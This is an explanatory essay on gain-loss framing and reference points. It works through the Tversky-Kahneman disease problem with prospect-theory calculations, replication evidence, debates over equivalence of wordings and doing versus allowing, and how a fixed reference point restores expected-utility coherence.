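# Gain-loss framing of harms and the choice of a reference point

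## What is gain-loss framing, and what does a reference point do?

Gain-loss framing means describing the same outcomes either as gains or as losses. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 of every 100 die. A health ministry can describe a vaccination plan by the lives it will save or by the deaths it will not prevent. Each description is a frame, and when people choose differently under different frames of the same outcomes, psychologists call the difference a framing effect. The effect matters most when someone decides about harms to other people, because the choice between two rescue plans may depend on how somebody worded the briefing. Psychologists have mostly asked why framing effects happen, while decision theorists ask whether a rational agent may choose in this way. Moral philosophers ask a related question about what state of affairs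 we should compare an event with before we call it a harm.

### The disease problem

The standard example is a classroom questionnaire from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. The students read about two programmes to combat the disease and were told to treat the estimates of each programme's consequences as exact. One group read the consequences described as lives saved, and a second group read them described as deaths.

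| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | A: 200 people saved. Chosen by 72% | B: 1/3 probability of 600 saved, 2/3 probability of nobody saved. Chosen by 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | C: 400 people die. Chosen by 22% | D: 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that 600 die. Chosen by 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead, so programmes A and C have the same result. B and D are also equivalent, and all four programmes leave 200 survivors on average. Even so, most students chose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

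Different students answered the two versions, so the percentages cannot show anyone changing their answer. But support for the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points between the wordings, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered inconsistently had they seen both. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, counts it among the best-established findings in psychology. Researchers still dispute whether the two wordings are equivalent, though, since "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned.

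Neither majority's choice is irrational on its own. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives can take programme A, and someone who thinks a chance of losing nobody is worth the risk can take programme B. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows both. In that theory, the agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) shows that it is easy to find a utility function that favours A over B, and equally easy to find one that favours D over C. But the same agent can't have both preferences if A has the same outcomes as C, and B the same as D. Utility depends on the outcome, so whoever prefers A to B must then also prefer C to D.

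This requirement, that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same preference, is called description invariance or extensionality. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated it with mountains. If one peak looks taller from the valley and the other looks taller from the ridge, a traveller concludes that at least one impression is wrong, even without knowing which. They also pointed out that the comparison is limited, because a surveyor can measure a mountain's true height but nobody can measure the true attractiveness of programme A.

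### Gains and losses from where?

A reference point is the level from which an agent measures gains and losses, and the two wordings of the disease problem suggest different ones. "Saved" suggests measuring from the 600 deaths that will occur if nobody does anything, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests measuring from a state in which all 600 people are alive, so each death is a loss. The same final state, with 200 people alive and 400 dead, therefore counts as +200 from the first reference point and −400 from the second.

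In the questionnaire, a single word moved the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman thought that outside the laboratory it is usually the state a person has adapted to, but that it is sometimes set by social norms, expectations, or the level a person aspires to, realistic or not. In their example, a bettor has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race of the day. Compared with the bettor's current position, the bet could bring a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. But a bettor who still uses that morning as the reference point sees a chance to break even, at the risk of being down $150 instead of $140. This second view makes the bet more tempting, and Tversky and Kahneman cited the observation that long shots are most popular in the last race.

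Valuing outcomes by their distance from such a point, as well as or instead of by what they are, is reference dependence. It would do little harm to consistency if people valued gains and losses evenly. Two features of how people actually value them cause the trouble, and both belong to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed as a description of how people choose under risk. (It was never meant as advice.)

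One of these features is diminishing sensitivity, which means that people care less about each further unit the farther they already are from the reference point. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same holds for losses. The other is loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. This is why many people turn down a fair bet on a coin toss. Loss aversion also appears when there is no risk. When shops wanted to pass on the cost of handling credit cards, the card industry asked them to label the price difference a discount for cash rather than a surcharge for cards. The customer pays the same either way. But a surcharge makes the lower price the reference point, so paying by card feels like a loss, whereas a discount makes the higher price the reference point, so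 the card user only forgoes a gain.

### Working through the numbers

Thirteen years after the first version of the theory came one with numbers in it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students spend three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles for money and sums they could have for certain. They then fitted a curve to each student's choices. With the median values of that fit, the value of a change x from the reference point is

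v(x) = x^0.88 when x is a gain or zero,

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 when x is a loss.

The exponent of 0.88 expresses diminishing sensitivity. Since it lies below 1, doubling a gain multiplies its value by only about 1.84. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion. Applied to the disease problem, with each probability taken at face value, the function gives these results:

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
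|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8 |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −417.7 |

The certain programme has the higher value when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble does when they are described as deaths, since −417.7 is the less negative of the two values. The students' choices followed this pattern.

The reversal comes from diminishing sensitivity, not loss aversion. In the lives-lost wording, every outcome is a loss or zero, so the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 multiplies the values of both options and cannot change their order. Without it, the certain loss has a value of −194.9 and the gamble −185.6, so the agent still prefers the gamble. For an exponent a, the agent prefers the certain gain to the gamble whenever (1/3)^a is greater than 1/3, and prefers the gamble to the certain loss whenever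 (2/3)^a is greater than 2/3. Both conditions hold for every exponent between 0 and 1. At exactly 1, the certain programme and the gamble tie in both wordings, however strong the agent's loss aversion.

Saving 600 lives does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving everyone seems worse than saving 200 people for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths do not feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so risking 600 deaths for a one-third chance of none seems better than accepting 400 certain deaths.

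The calculation above leaves out another part of prospect theory, which is that people also appear to distort probabilities, giving too much weight to small ones and too little to moderate and large ones. DeKay notes that this distortion, the curved value function or the two combined can predict the framing effect. With the 1992 estimates, the distortion matters mostly for losses. A one-third chance of a gain receives a weight of about 0.336, almost exactly its true size, while a two-thirds chance of a loss receives only about 0.564. This raises the value of the gamble in the lives-lost wording from −417.7 to about −353 and widens its lead over the sure option. If the same weights applied to an agent without diminishing sensitivity, the gamble would win in both wordings (barely in the lives-saved wording, at 201.6 against 200), so on these estimates the reversal requires the curved value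 function.

The 1992 exponent came from 25 students, and later evidence supports its direction better than its exact value. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering some 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average estimates correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which means a stronger curve than in 1992. In the disease problem, the certain programme's lead in the lives-saved wording would rise from 14 percent to about 44 percent. In the lives-lost wording, the certain deaths would count as about 12 percent worse than the gamble, up from 5 percent. Imai and colleagues also found that the estimates vary widely between studies, and that the method of asking predicts them better than anything else the team recorded. This fits poorly with a theory that treats the curve as a stable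 fact about a person's preferences.

The curve is also probably less well established for lives than for money. The 1992 students chose among dollar amounts, so putting 200 or 600 people into the formula illustrates a mechanism and does not measure how anyone values lives. There is some evidence that the mechanism applies to lives too. *Compassion Fade*, a paper on donations to children in need, cites experiments by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues in which people valued a life less when it was part of a larger tragedy. But in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, people who answered questions about fires, air crashes and accidents at sea leaned towards the risky rescue, yet their willingness to save one more person did not fall significantly as the number in danger rose.

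### When one option helps some people and harms others

Loss aversion had no influence on the disease problem because neither wording mixed gains with losses. It becomes decisive when a single option contains both. The students in the 1992 experiment also considered coin tosses that could win or lose them money. The median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept a possible loss of $100, and $101 to accept a possible loss of $50. The general finding has held up well. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, analyzed 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This is a little below 2.25 but still close to two to one.

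In those coin tosses, the same person could win or lose. Public decisions often benefit some people and harm others. Suppose a river is about to flood a town and drown 100 people. Engineers can divert the water, which would save them but drown 60 people in a second town. A planner who uses the 1992 function to add up the values for both towns could start from either of two reference points.

If the planner measures from what will happen without any diversion, the first town gains 100 lives, worth about 57.5, and the second loses 60, worth about −82.6. Diverting the river then scores about −25.1 and leaving it alone scores zero, so the planner leaves it alone and 100 people drown. If the planner measures from a state in which nobody drowns, all deaths are losses. Leaving the river alone then scores about −129.5 and diverting it scores about −82.6, so the planner diverts it and 60 people drown.

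Without the multiplier, the first calculation would give 57.5 minus 36.7, which favours the diversion, as the second calculation does. The example assumes that a planner may add gains and losses across towns as though they belonged to one person, which prospect theory does not claim. The sums also leave out an objection many people would raise, that the diversion kills people who were safe. Still, changing the reference point reverses the decision, and the people in the two towns have opposite interests in which one the planner uses.

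### Having to choose a description

Some framing effects have an obvious cure. In another of the 1981 problems, students made two choices about money together. In the first, they could have $240 for certain or a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and 84 percent took the certain $240. In the second, they could lose $750 for certain or take a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000, and 87 percent took the gamble. Of these students, 73 percent made both popular choices. Together, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined options to another group of 86 students, all of them picked the better one. The combined description is plainly the better one to use, because people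 can see the mistake in it that they miss when the choices are described separately.

The disease problem can't be resolved this way. A student who sees both wordings side by side will notice the conflict but won't learn whether to give up the caution of the first answer or the boldness of the second. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the theory of rational choice requires people to remove their inconsistencies but gives no guidance on how to do it. One approach they suggested was to ask "What will I feel then?" and keep the frame that best matches the later experience. This may help a bettor or a theatre-goer, but it is much less useful to an official whose decision determines which other people will survive to experience the outcome.

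They also remarked that adopting a frame is an ethically significant act when framing changes how people experience the consequences. The flood gives a further reason to think so, which does not depend on how anyone feels about the outcome. An agent that must not let wording change its choices, whether it is a person, a public agency or a language model, could apply one reference point everywhere. It would then give the same answer to both descriptions of the river. But consistency alone does not determine which reference point to pick, and depending on the pick, either 100 people in one town or 60 in the other will drown. It is unclear what could justify that choice to the people who lose by it.

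## Are the two descriptions really the same choice?

Tversky and Kahneman's result is evidence of human inconsistency only if other people respond as their students did and the two wordings describe the same choice. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that other people respond this way. But readers may think the wordings differ in the facts they give, what they reveal about the speaker's opinion, or the cause of the deaths. Someone who changes their choice for one of these reasons has not obviously contradicted themselves.

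### How robust is the effect?

In 1998 Kühberger pooled more than 200 effect sizes from over 100 framing studies with about 30,000 participants. Across many kinds of task, the average difference between the wordings was 0.31 standard deviations, or roughly 15 percentage points if choices would otherwise split evenly. A year later Kühberger and colleagues analyzed more than 40 studies, looking only at problems resembling the disease problem. In these, 63 percent of people chose the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41 percent when it was worded as a loss. Steiger and Kühberger updated the general analysis in 2018 and corrected it for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print significant results and leave out the rest. The corrected effect was 0.52 standard deviations, larger than the 1998 figure even though such corrections usually shrink an effect.

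In the Many Labs project of 2014, 36 teams ran the same experiment and Klein and colleagues combined every result, so publication bias can't have influenced the outcome. They found an effect of 0.60, equivalent to a gap between about 36 and 64 percent. This is still only between 53 and 67 percent of the size of the original effect.

*To save or lose?* (Im and Chen, 2022) has the largest sample, 102,830 people in 49 countries who answered a version of the disease problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. The framing effect appeared in every country. Its overall size on Cohen's h, a scale for differences between two percentages, was 0.612 (95 percent confidence interval 0.568 to 0.656), which is about 30 percentage points around an even split. The 1981 percentages give an h of about 1.05, so the worldwide effect is a little under 60 percent of the original, in line with Many Labs. People in more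 collectivist societies chose the safe option less often under both wordings, and there was some sign that the framing effect was smaller in their countries.

One careful replication from the same year failed. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 respondents in a large American election survey in the autumn of 2020 to imagine running their state's pandemic policy. Lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They could instead loosen the rules in a way that would save 200 of those people for certain, or in a way that had a one-third chance of saving them all. Responses to the lives-saved and lives-lost wordings differed by only about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

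Gaines had expected that people living through a pandemic would think harder about the question. His data give this explanation little support. Among the 134 respondents who said that a friend, relative or co-worker had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points, compared with 6 points among those who knew nobody who had died. The groups were small, and the 20-point gap could be due to chance. He had also changed the wording slightly, repeating the total of 600 in the lives-saved version, which may have made it easier to see that the options were equal on average. But his results differed most from the original in the lives-lost version, where the total was not repeated. Gaines compared his estimate with 11 others from six articles that also reported results for the problem from 2020. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs result, so his estimate was unusually small.

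All of these studies asked about imaginary decisions. But Gaines retells Kahneman's story that Tversky gave the problem to public-health officials, who were as susceptible to the framing as everyone else. When they learned that their answers as a group were inconsistent, they were embarrassed and said nothing.

### "At least 200"

As the psychologist David Mandel pointed out in *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?* (2014), subtracting 200 from 600 proves the wordings equivalent only if "200" means exactly 200, and in everyday English it often doesn't. Someone who says they have $20 for lunch hasn't denied having $25. So readers might understand the sure programme as saving at least 200 people in one version and as leaving at least 400 dead in the other.

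These would be very different programmes. Suppose a reader takes the numbers as minimums and thinks every higher number is equally likely. "At least 200 saved" then means anything from 200 to 600 survivors, or 400 on average. "At least 400 die" means anything from 400 to 600 deaths, or 100 survivors on average. The gamble offers 200 survivors on average in both versions. A reader who only wants to save as many people as possible should therefore take the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most of the students did.

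Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly" to the sure option. With about 38 people in each group, 58 percent chose the sure option in the original lives-saved wording and 26 percent in the lives-lost wording. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap halved, but with groups this small the change could easily have been chance (p = 0.293). In another experiment, he asked 147 people how they understood the numbers. Yeo reports in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* that 64 percent said "at least" and 30 percent said "exactly" when the description covered only some of the people at risk. Mandel found a framing effect among those who took the numbers as minimums, but not among those who took them as exact.

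The test with "exactly" has not held up well. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated it with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn always uses the word when he runs the problem in class. Over two years, with 250 students in total, 63 percent chose to save exactly 200 people for certain, but only 25 percent chose to let exactly 400 die. Mandel wrote a rejoinder, and people do interpret the numbers differently. When he presented the choice as one about scarce medical resources, most participants took the lives-saved figure as a maximum. But Chick and colleagues objected that people who are asked what they understood after they have chosen may report whichever reading makes their choice look sensible.

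A better way to rule out "at least" is to say what happens to everyone, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved." Earlier studies had usually found that such complete descriptions removed the effect, but most of them had fewer than 100 participants for this comparison. DeKay ran a much larger test with 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some read complete descriptions, and others read versions in which DeKay had cut the good or the bad part of an option. The table translates four of the comparisons into the numbers of the original disease problem and shows how often people chose the gamble.

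| Comparison | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 200 saved, or the full gamble: 23.8% | 400 die, or the full gamble: 47.5% |
| Complete descriptions | 200 saved and 400 not saved, or the full gamble: 25.0% | 200 do not die and 400 die, or the full gamble: 34.9% |
| Parts chosen to enlarge the effect | 200 saved, or 2/3 chance that none are saved: 11.3% | 400 die, or 1/3 chance that none die: 82.3% |
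| Parts chosen to reverse it | 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance that 600 are saved: 62.0% | 200 do not die, or 2/3 chance that 600 die: 20.7% |

By choosing which half of an outcome to leave out, DeKay could widen the gap to 71 points or produce a 41-point gap in the opposite direction. Mandel's account predicts this pattern, because "at least 400 will not be saved" makes the sure programme sound worse and "at least 200 will not die" makes it sound better. A simpler account, that people prefer an option when they hear only good things about it, predicts the pattern too. Cutting part of the gamble influenced choices nearly twice as much as cutting part of the sure option, which favours the simpler account because Mandel had found that people are less likely to read "at least" into the gamble.

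Neither account explains why complete descriptions still produced a gap of 10 points. This gap is less than half of the standard one, and most people chose the sure option under both wordings. But it was clearly significant, and it confirmed a result that DeKay and Dou obtained in 2024 from only 97 people. DeKay proposes that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". This would make the sure option slightly more attractive in the "saved" wording and slightly less attractive in the "die" wording. When he added this to his statistical model, the remaining effect of the wording was small and no longer significant. If he is right, people who had all the numbers still responded to how the phrases sounded.

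Outside the laboratory, descriptions are rarely complete. Yeo discusses a doctor who tells a patient that 90 of 100 people survive a treatment because the patient is then more likely to accept it. In one study of hypothetical cancer treatments, acceptance of an option rose from 18 to 47 percent when the researchers described the treatments by deaths instead of survival. If patients read such figures as "at least", they misunderstand their own risk, and how far off they can be depends on the wording. "At least 10 die" allows up to 90 more deaths, while "at least 90 survive" allows only 10 more survivors. Yeo concludes that doctors should say "exactly" or give both figures. That is reasonable advice even if Mandel's explanation applies to only some patients, since the doctor only has to add a few words.

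### What the speaker's choice of words gives away

A listener can learn different things from two sentences that state the same facts, because the speaker chose which one to say. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie called this information leakage in a 2006 paper. People tend to describe a thing by whichever property has turned out higher than expected. For example, they call a glass "half full" if someone has just filled it to the middle and "half empty" if someone has drunk from it. Listeners notice this pattern. They also hear more approval when someone says that a basketball player makes 40 percent of his shots than when someone says that he misses 60 percent.

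Such hints can be useful to a patient. Suppose that half of all new treatments work better than the standard one, and that surgeons quote the survival rate for 80 percent of the better treatments but only 40 percent of the others, and the death rate for the rest. A patient who doesn't know the standard rate and hears a survival rate should put the chance that the new treatment is better at two thirds. If the surgeon quotes the death rate, the chance is only one quarter. So the patient can respond to the wording without being inconsistent.

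Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud formalized this idea in 2009, using the decision theory of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. In that theory people have preferences between propositions, and the desirability of a proposition A is an average over the situations w in which it could be true:

Des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × Des(w)

If A and B are true in exactly the same situations, they must have the same desirability. But someone who hears A learns both that A is true and that the speaker chose to say A, and the same goes for B. These combined propositions are true in different situations, so their desirabilities may differ. A listener who values them differently still obeys extensionality, and seems to violate it only to an observer who leaves the speaker out of the description. Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud showed that this result also holds in a broader family of theories than expected utility.

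It is less clear how much of the framing effect in the disease problem this explains. A survival rate can hint at how a treatment compares with alternatives the patient knows nothing about. In the disease problem, however, participants see both programmes and are told to treat the estimates as exact. The wording could still suggest which programme the author favours, and some people may take that as advice. Experimenters assign the wordings at random, but a participant who sees only one of them cannot know that. Experimenters could test this by tossing a coin in front of participants to decide which wording they read. Any framing effect that remained could not be due to leakage.

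The experiments also may not show how well people choose in ordinary life. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* separates errors, which violate a norm in the laboratory, from mistakes, which happen in ordinary conditions and have consequences. A habit of listening for hints may produce an error on a questionnaire and still serve people well with a surgeon who chooses words for a reason, though it serves them badly when the speaker is a lobbyist.

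### Is letting someone die a missed gain?

Many people are sure that killing is worse than letting die, even though they would hesitate to say that 400 of 600 people dying is worse than 200 of them being saved. In an example from *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo, 2018), a jogger who runs past a drowning stranger has allowed a death, while someone who holds the stranger under has caused one. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that this difference matters morally. It is non-consequentialist, meaning that the rightness of an act depends on more than its results.

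Philippa Foot illustrated the doctrine with two rescues. In one, you can save five people from drowning or one person elsewhere, but not both. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. The usual verdict is that you may save the five in the first case but not in the second, although five people live and one dies each time.

Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, suspected that prospect theory could explain this verdict without any moral doctrine. The person on the road is alive and will stay alive if you do nothing, so killing them is a loss. The person you fail to rescue was going to die anyway, so not saving them is a missed gain. People weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, so killing seems worse. If this fully explains the verdict, philosophers who appeal to such verdicts have mistaken a quirk of decision-making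 for a moral insight.

But loss aversion of the ordinary size is too weak to produce the verdict. If we take the same liberty of adding up lives as in the flood example, the 1992 function gives saving five people a value of about 4.1 and killing one a value of −2.25. Driving over the person to save the five therefore still has a positive total value. The loss-aversion coefficient would have to exceed 4.1, about double the average that Brown and colleagues found, to make the total negative. Dreisbach's (2012) reconstruction of Horowitz's argument, in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, has the same difficulty, since saving the five ranks first in both rescues, though by a smaller margin in the second. The smaller margin could explain why people feel more reluctant to drive over someone, but not why they think it forbidden. Perhaps people weigh lives quite differently from money,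 but then Horowitz would need evidence about how they weigh lives.

Kamm (1998) replied in the next issue of the same journal, in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*. According to Colombo, Kamm holds that gains and losses concern where people end up, while doing and allowing concern how an agent's conduct led there. The first distinction can change without the second, as it does in the disease problem. The disease causes the deaths, so officials only allow them, whichever programme they pick and whichever wording they read. People's choices still change with the wording. In Kamm's terms, the first wording presents the 400 deaths as gains that the officials deny to people who were about to die, and the second presents them as losses that the officials fail to prevent.

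Kamm also thought the psychologists had matched their examples carelessly. Dreisbach retells her objection to a pair of cases about snow shovels. People think it unfair for a shop to raise the price of shovels after a spring blizzard, but fair for a shop to keep its price the same when the shovels start to cost it less. Kahneman's explanation was that customers feel entitled to the current price, so a rise is a loss and the absence of a cut is only a missed gain. But only the first case includes a blizzard. Without the blizzard, Kamm argued, the price rise no longer seems clearly unfair, even though customers lose just as much. Another reply, *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999), disputes how Horowitz used the intuitions. It argues that moral thinking includes reflecting on first reactions, and that a psychological explanation of those reactions doesn't show that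 people would abandon them on reflection.

### What kills the 400?

Kamm assumed that the disease causes the deaths, but Dreisbach doubted that every reader would. The questionnaire mentions programmes to "combat the disease" without describing them. "Saved" suggests healthy people and a vaccine. Programme A might be a proven vaccine with only 200 doses, and programme B an experimental one with plenty of doses. Choosing B would risk the lives of 200 people you could have protected for certain, which is closer to harming them than running out of vaccine is. "Will die" suggests people who are already infected. Programme C might be a known treatment that fails for 400 of them, and programme D an experimental treatment that works for everyone or for no one. With all 600 facing death, it may seem fairer to choose D, which gives everyone the same chance.

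A non-consequentialist could defend both choices as answers to two different questions, so the same person could make both without contradiction. Dreisbach and Daniel Guevara later developed this argument in their paper *The Asian Disease Problem and the Ethical Implications of Prospect Theory*. They suggest that "400 will die" may lead readers to think that the programme itself kills people, in which case the choice is between a certain harm and a gamble on harm. These interpretations are plausible, but nobody had asked the participants what they were imagining.

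To keep readers from blaming the programme for the deaths, the philosopher Richard Chappell proposed in *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017) telling them that "400 will die of the disease". He expected people to keep gambling under this wording, which would mean that concern about causing harm was not the reason for their choice. A commenter on his blog objected that "If program A is adopted, 400 people will die of the disease" can still sound as though adopting the programme causes the deaths. Chappell then suggested saying that 400 people will "still" or "nonetheless" die of it, and adding "exactly" to address Mandel's worry. The commenter thought this would probably work. It is a good design for an experiment, but both were relying on their own sense of how the sentences read.

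DeKay's results help indirectly, because the wording affected choices in all four of his scenarios, including the crops and the $15,000 investment. A moral rule against causing deaths can't explain why people gamble more with money when the outcomes are described as losses. The rule might still contribute to the effect when lives are at stake, but the effect doesn't depend on it.

Colombo uses the distinction between doing and allowing differently. Dreisbach and Guevara think that readers imagine different events, whereas Colombo thinks that the wording can make people classify the same event differently. If the reference point is that everyone dies, programme A looks like doing good for 200 people while allowing 400 deaths as a side effect. If the reference point is that everyone lives, programme C looks like causing 400 deaths. People are more willing to take a risk to avoid doing harm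 than to avoid allowing it, so they switch to the risky programme. One weakness is that Colombo describes programme C as "killing" 400 people, when participants were told only that 400 people will die. Her account also fits the same percentages as the standard one, so the original data can't be used to choose between them.

If she is right, the moral distinction doesn't excuse the inconsistency. Someone who classifies the same programme as doing harm or allowing harm depending on the verb has been influenced by framing. Colombo accepts this. She rejects Kamm's claim that careful thought will reveal the correct classification, because Kamm needs a definition of doing harm to get that result, and philosophers were supposed to derive that definition from people's judgements about cases. She defends the distinction by arguing that most cases are clearer than the disease problem, and that wording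 misleads people mainly when neither option is plainly required or forbidden. Colombo (2024) later describes doing and allowing as a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually tracks things that matter, such as the agent's intentions and how severe and likely the harm is. This seems to explain why the labels are useful, and also why a person shouldn't rely on them when someone else has chosen the verb.

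### Which effects survive?

The standard disease problem is an impure example of framing. The description of the sure option is incomplete in each version, so people who switch between versions are not necessarily irrational. The cash discount and the credit card surcharge are impure for a different reason. Customers can infer from the labels which price the shop regards as normal, and they may care about that.

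The 10-point gap that remained under complete descriptions is the best candidate for a true framing effect. Ambiguous numbers can't explain it, and an explanation based on lethal programmes can't account for the similar pattern in choices about money and crops. Leakage is harder to exclude, because DeKay's participants didn't know that chance had determined their wording. An experiment that combined complete descriptions, a visible coin toss and Chappell's "still" would settle the matter better than any existing experiment. So far, each added precaution has shrunk the effect without eliminating it.

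Experiments on animals show that gain-loss effects do not require language. Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. The birds' attitude to risk depended on what they had come to expect, much as it does in people, and incomplete wording could not have caused the effect. But the birds had different histories as well as different reference points, so they weren't responding to two descriptions of one situation. Their behaviour was therefore reference-dependent without violating description invariance.

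These distinctions determine what an agent should ignore when it is supposed to ignore wording. It should notice when a briefing accounts for only 200 of 600 people, and it may ask why the author mentioned only the survivors. Once it knows what happens to all 600, that the disease causes every death, and that a coin toss decided the wording, it has no other fact to justify choosing differently when the wording changes. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that valuing one outcome differently under two descriptions can be rational even for someone who knows the descriptions are equivalent. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, found this unconvincing and complained that Bermúdez had barely discussed whether the descriptions in the experiments were equivalent.

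## Does coherence require an agent to give up its reference point?

An agent that lets wording set its reference point can end up with a result that it would reject under any wording. Suppose it values outcomes with the 1992 function, takes probabilities at face value, and measures from whatever level each briefing suggests. It begins with a programme that will certainly save 221 of the 600 people. An adviser offers to replace this programme with the gamble from the disease problem and describes everything in deaths. Either 379 people die for certain, or there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. The gamble is worth as much to the agent as d certain deaths, where

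2.25 × d^0.88 = 2/3 × 2.25 × 600^0.88, so d = 600 × (2/3)^(1/0.88) ≈ 378.5.

Since 379 deaths are slightly worse than 378.5, the agent accepts the gamble. A second adviser then describes the same gamble as a one-third chance of saving 600 people and offers a programme that saves 173 for certain. In this wording, the gamble is worth s certain survivors, where

s^0.88 = 1/3 × 600^0.88, so s = 600 × (1/3)^(1/0.88) ≈ 172.2.

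The agent accepts again. Two changes of wording have left it with 48 fewer survivors, though it has learned nothing new about the disease. It can't defend the result as a matter of taste either, because it prefers 221 survivors to 173 in both wordings.

A third adviser could continue from there by describing the 173 certain survivors as 427 certain deaths. The agent would then give up those survivors even for a worse gamble, with only a 26 percent chance of saving everyone. Described in survivors, that gamble is worth slightly less than 130 certain survivors, so the agent would then settle for 130. With the more strongly curved averages that Imai and colleagues found, the loss in the first round would be larger, because the agent would go from about 260 certain survivors to about 117.

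Philosophers use the term "money pump" for an agent that pays to end up with something it could have had for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a dean who has three job contracts to offer a candidate. The candidate prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges the candidate has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

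Gustafsson doesn't find this simple version convincing. A candidate who knew which offers were coming could stop after the first exchange, seeing that the second would lead to the third and so back to the original contract with less money. A candidate who didn't know could be exploited, but being exploited by someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. He then constructs money pumps that also work against agents who look ahead. Looking ahead would also protect our agent, which would keep its 221 survivors if it foresaw the second briefing. But to do that, it would have to recognise that both briefings describe the same gamble and predict that it will value the gamble differently the second time. An agent that can do this has all it needs to correct the inconsistency. The loss could also happen by accident, without a swindler, if the two briefings came from departments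 with different drafting habits.

In *Description invariance*, the philosopher Fisher (2023) argues that attempts to apply the principle of description invariance to humans have paid too little attention to how often people fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent. A tired official who misses the connection between two long briefings makes a different kind of mistake from one who sees it and still chooses by the wording. An agent that can reliably subtract 221 from 600 needs to worry only about the second kind.

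### A reference point that stays where it is

The obvious remedy is to stop measuring from reference points altogether, but coherence demands less than that. Let x be the number of survivors and r the agent's reference point, also stated as a number of survivors. If an option leads to x₁ survivors with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, the agent gives it the score

Σ pᵢ × v(xᵢ − r).

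Now suppose that r is the same in every choice and under every description. Then v(x − r) depends on nothing except x, so we can define a new function u(x) = v(x − r) and write the score as

Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ).

This is the formula for expected utility, with u as the utility function, so the agent satisfies all the axioms of the theory. It can compare any two options, because each has a score (completeness). It never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because numbers can't be ordered in a circle (transitivity). If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10 percent chance of A to a 10 percent chance of B when the other 90 percent is the same in both cases, because this multiplies both scores by 0.1 and adds the same amount to each (independence). Small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference (continuity). The agent also satisfies description invariance, as long as it translates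 "221 saved" and "379 die" into x = 221 before it applies u.

The function u is steeper just below r than just above it, which creates a kink at r, and it flattens out in both directions. Expected utility theory allows this shape because it doesn't require a curve to be smooth or to bend the same way everywhere. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity are therefore both compatible with the theory as long as r stays fixed.

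The proof leaves r free to be anything. The table applies the 1992 function to the original disease problem from four fixed reference points.

| Reference point | Score of 200 certain survivors | Score of the gamble | Choice in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 survivors | 105.9 | 92.8 | Certain programme |
| 200 survivors | 0 | −93.9 | Certain programme |
| 400 survivors | −238.3 | −257.1 | Certain programme |
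| 600 survivors | −438.5 | −417.7 | Gamble |

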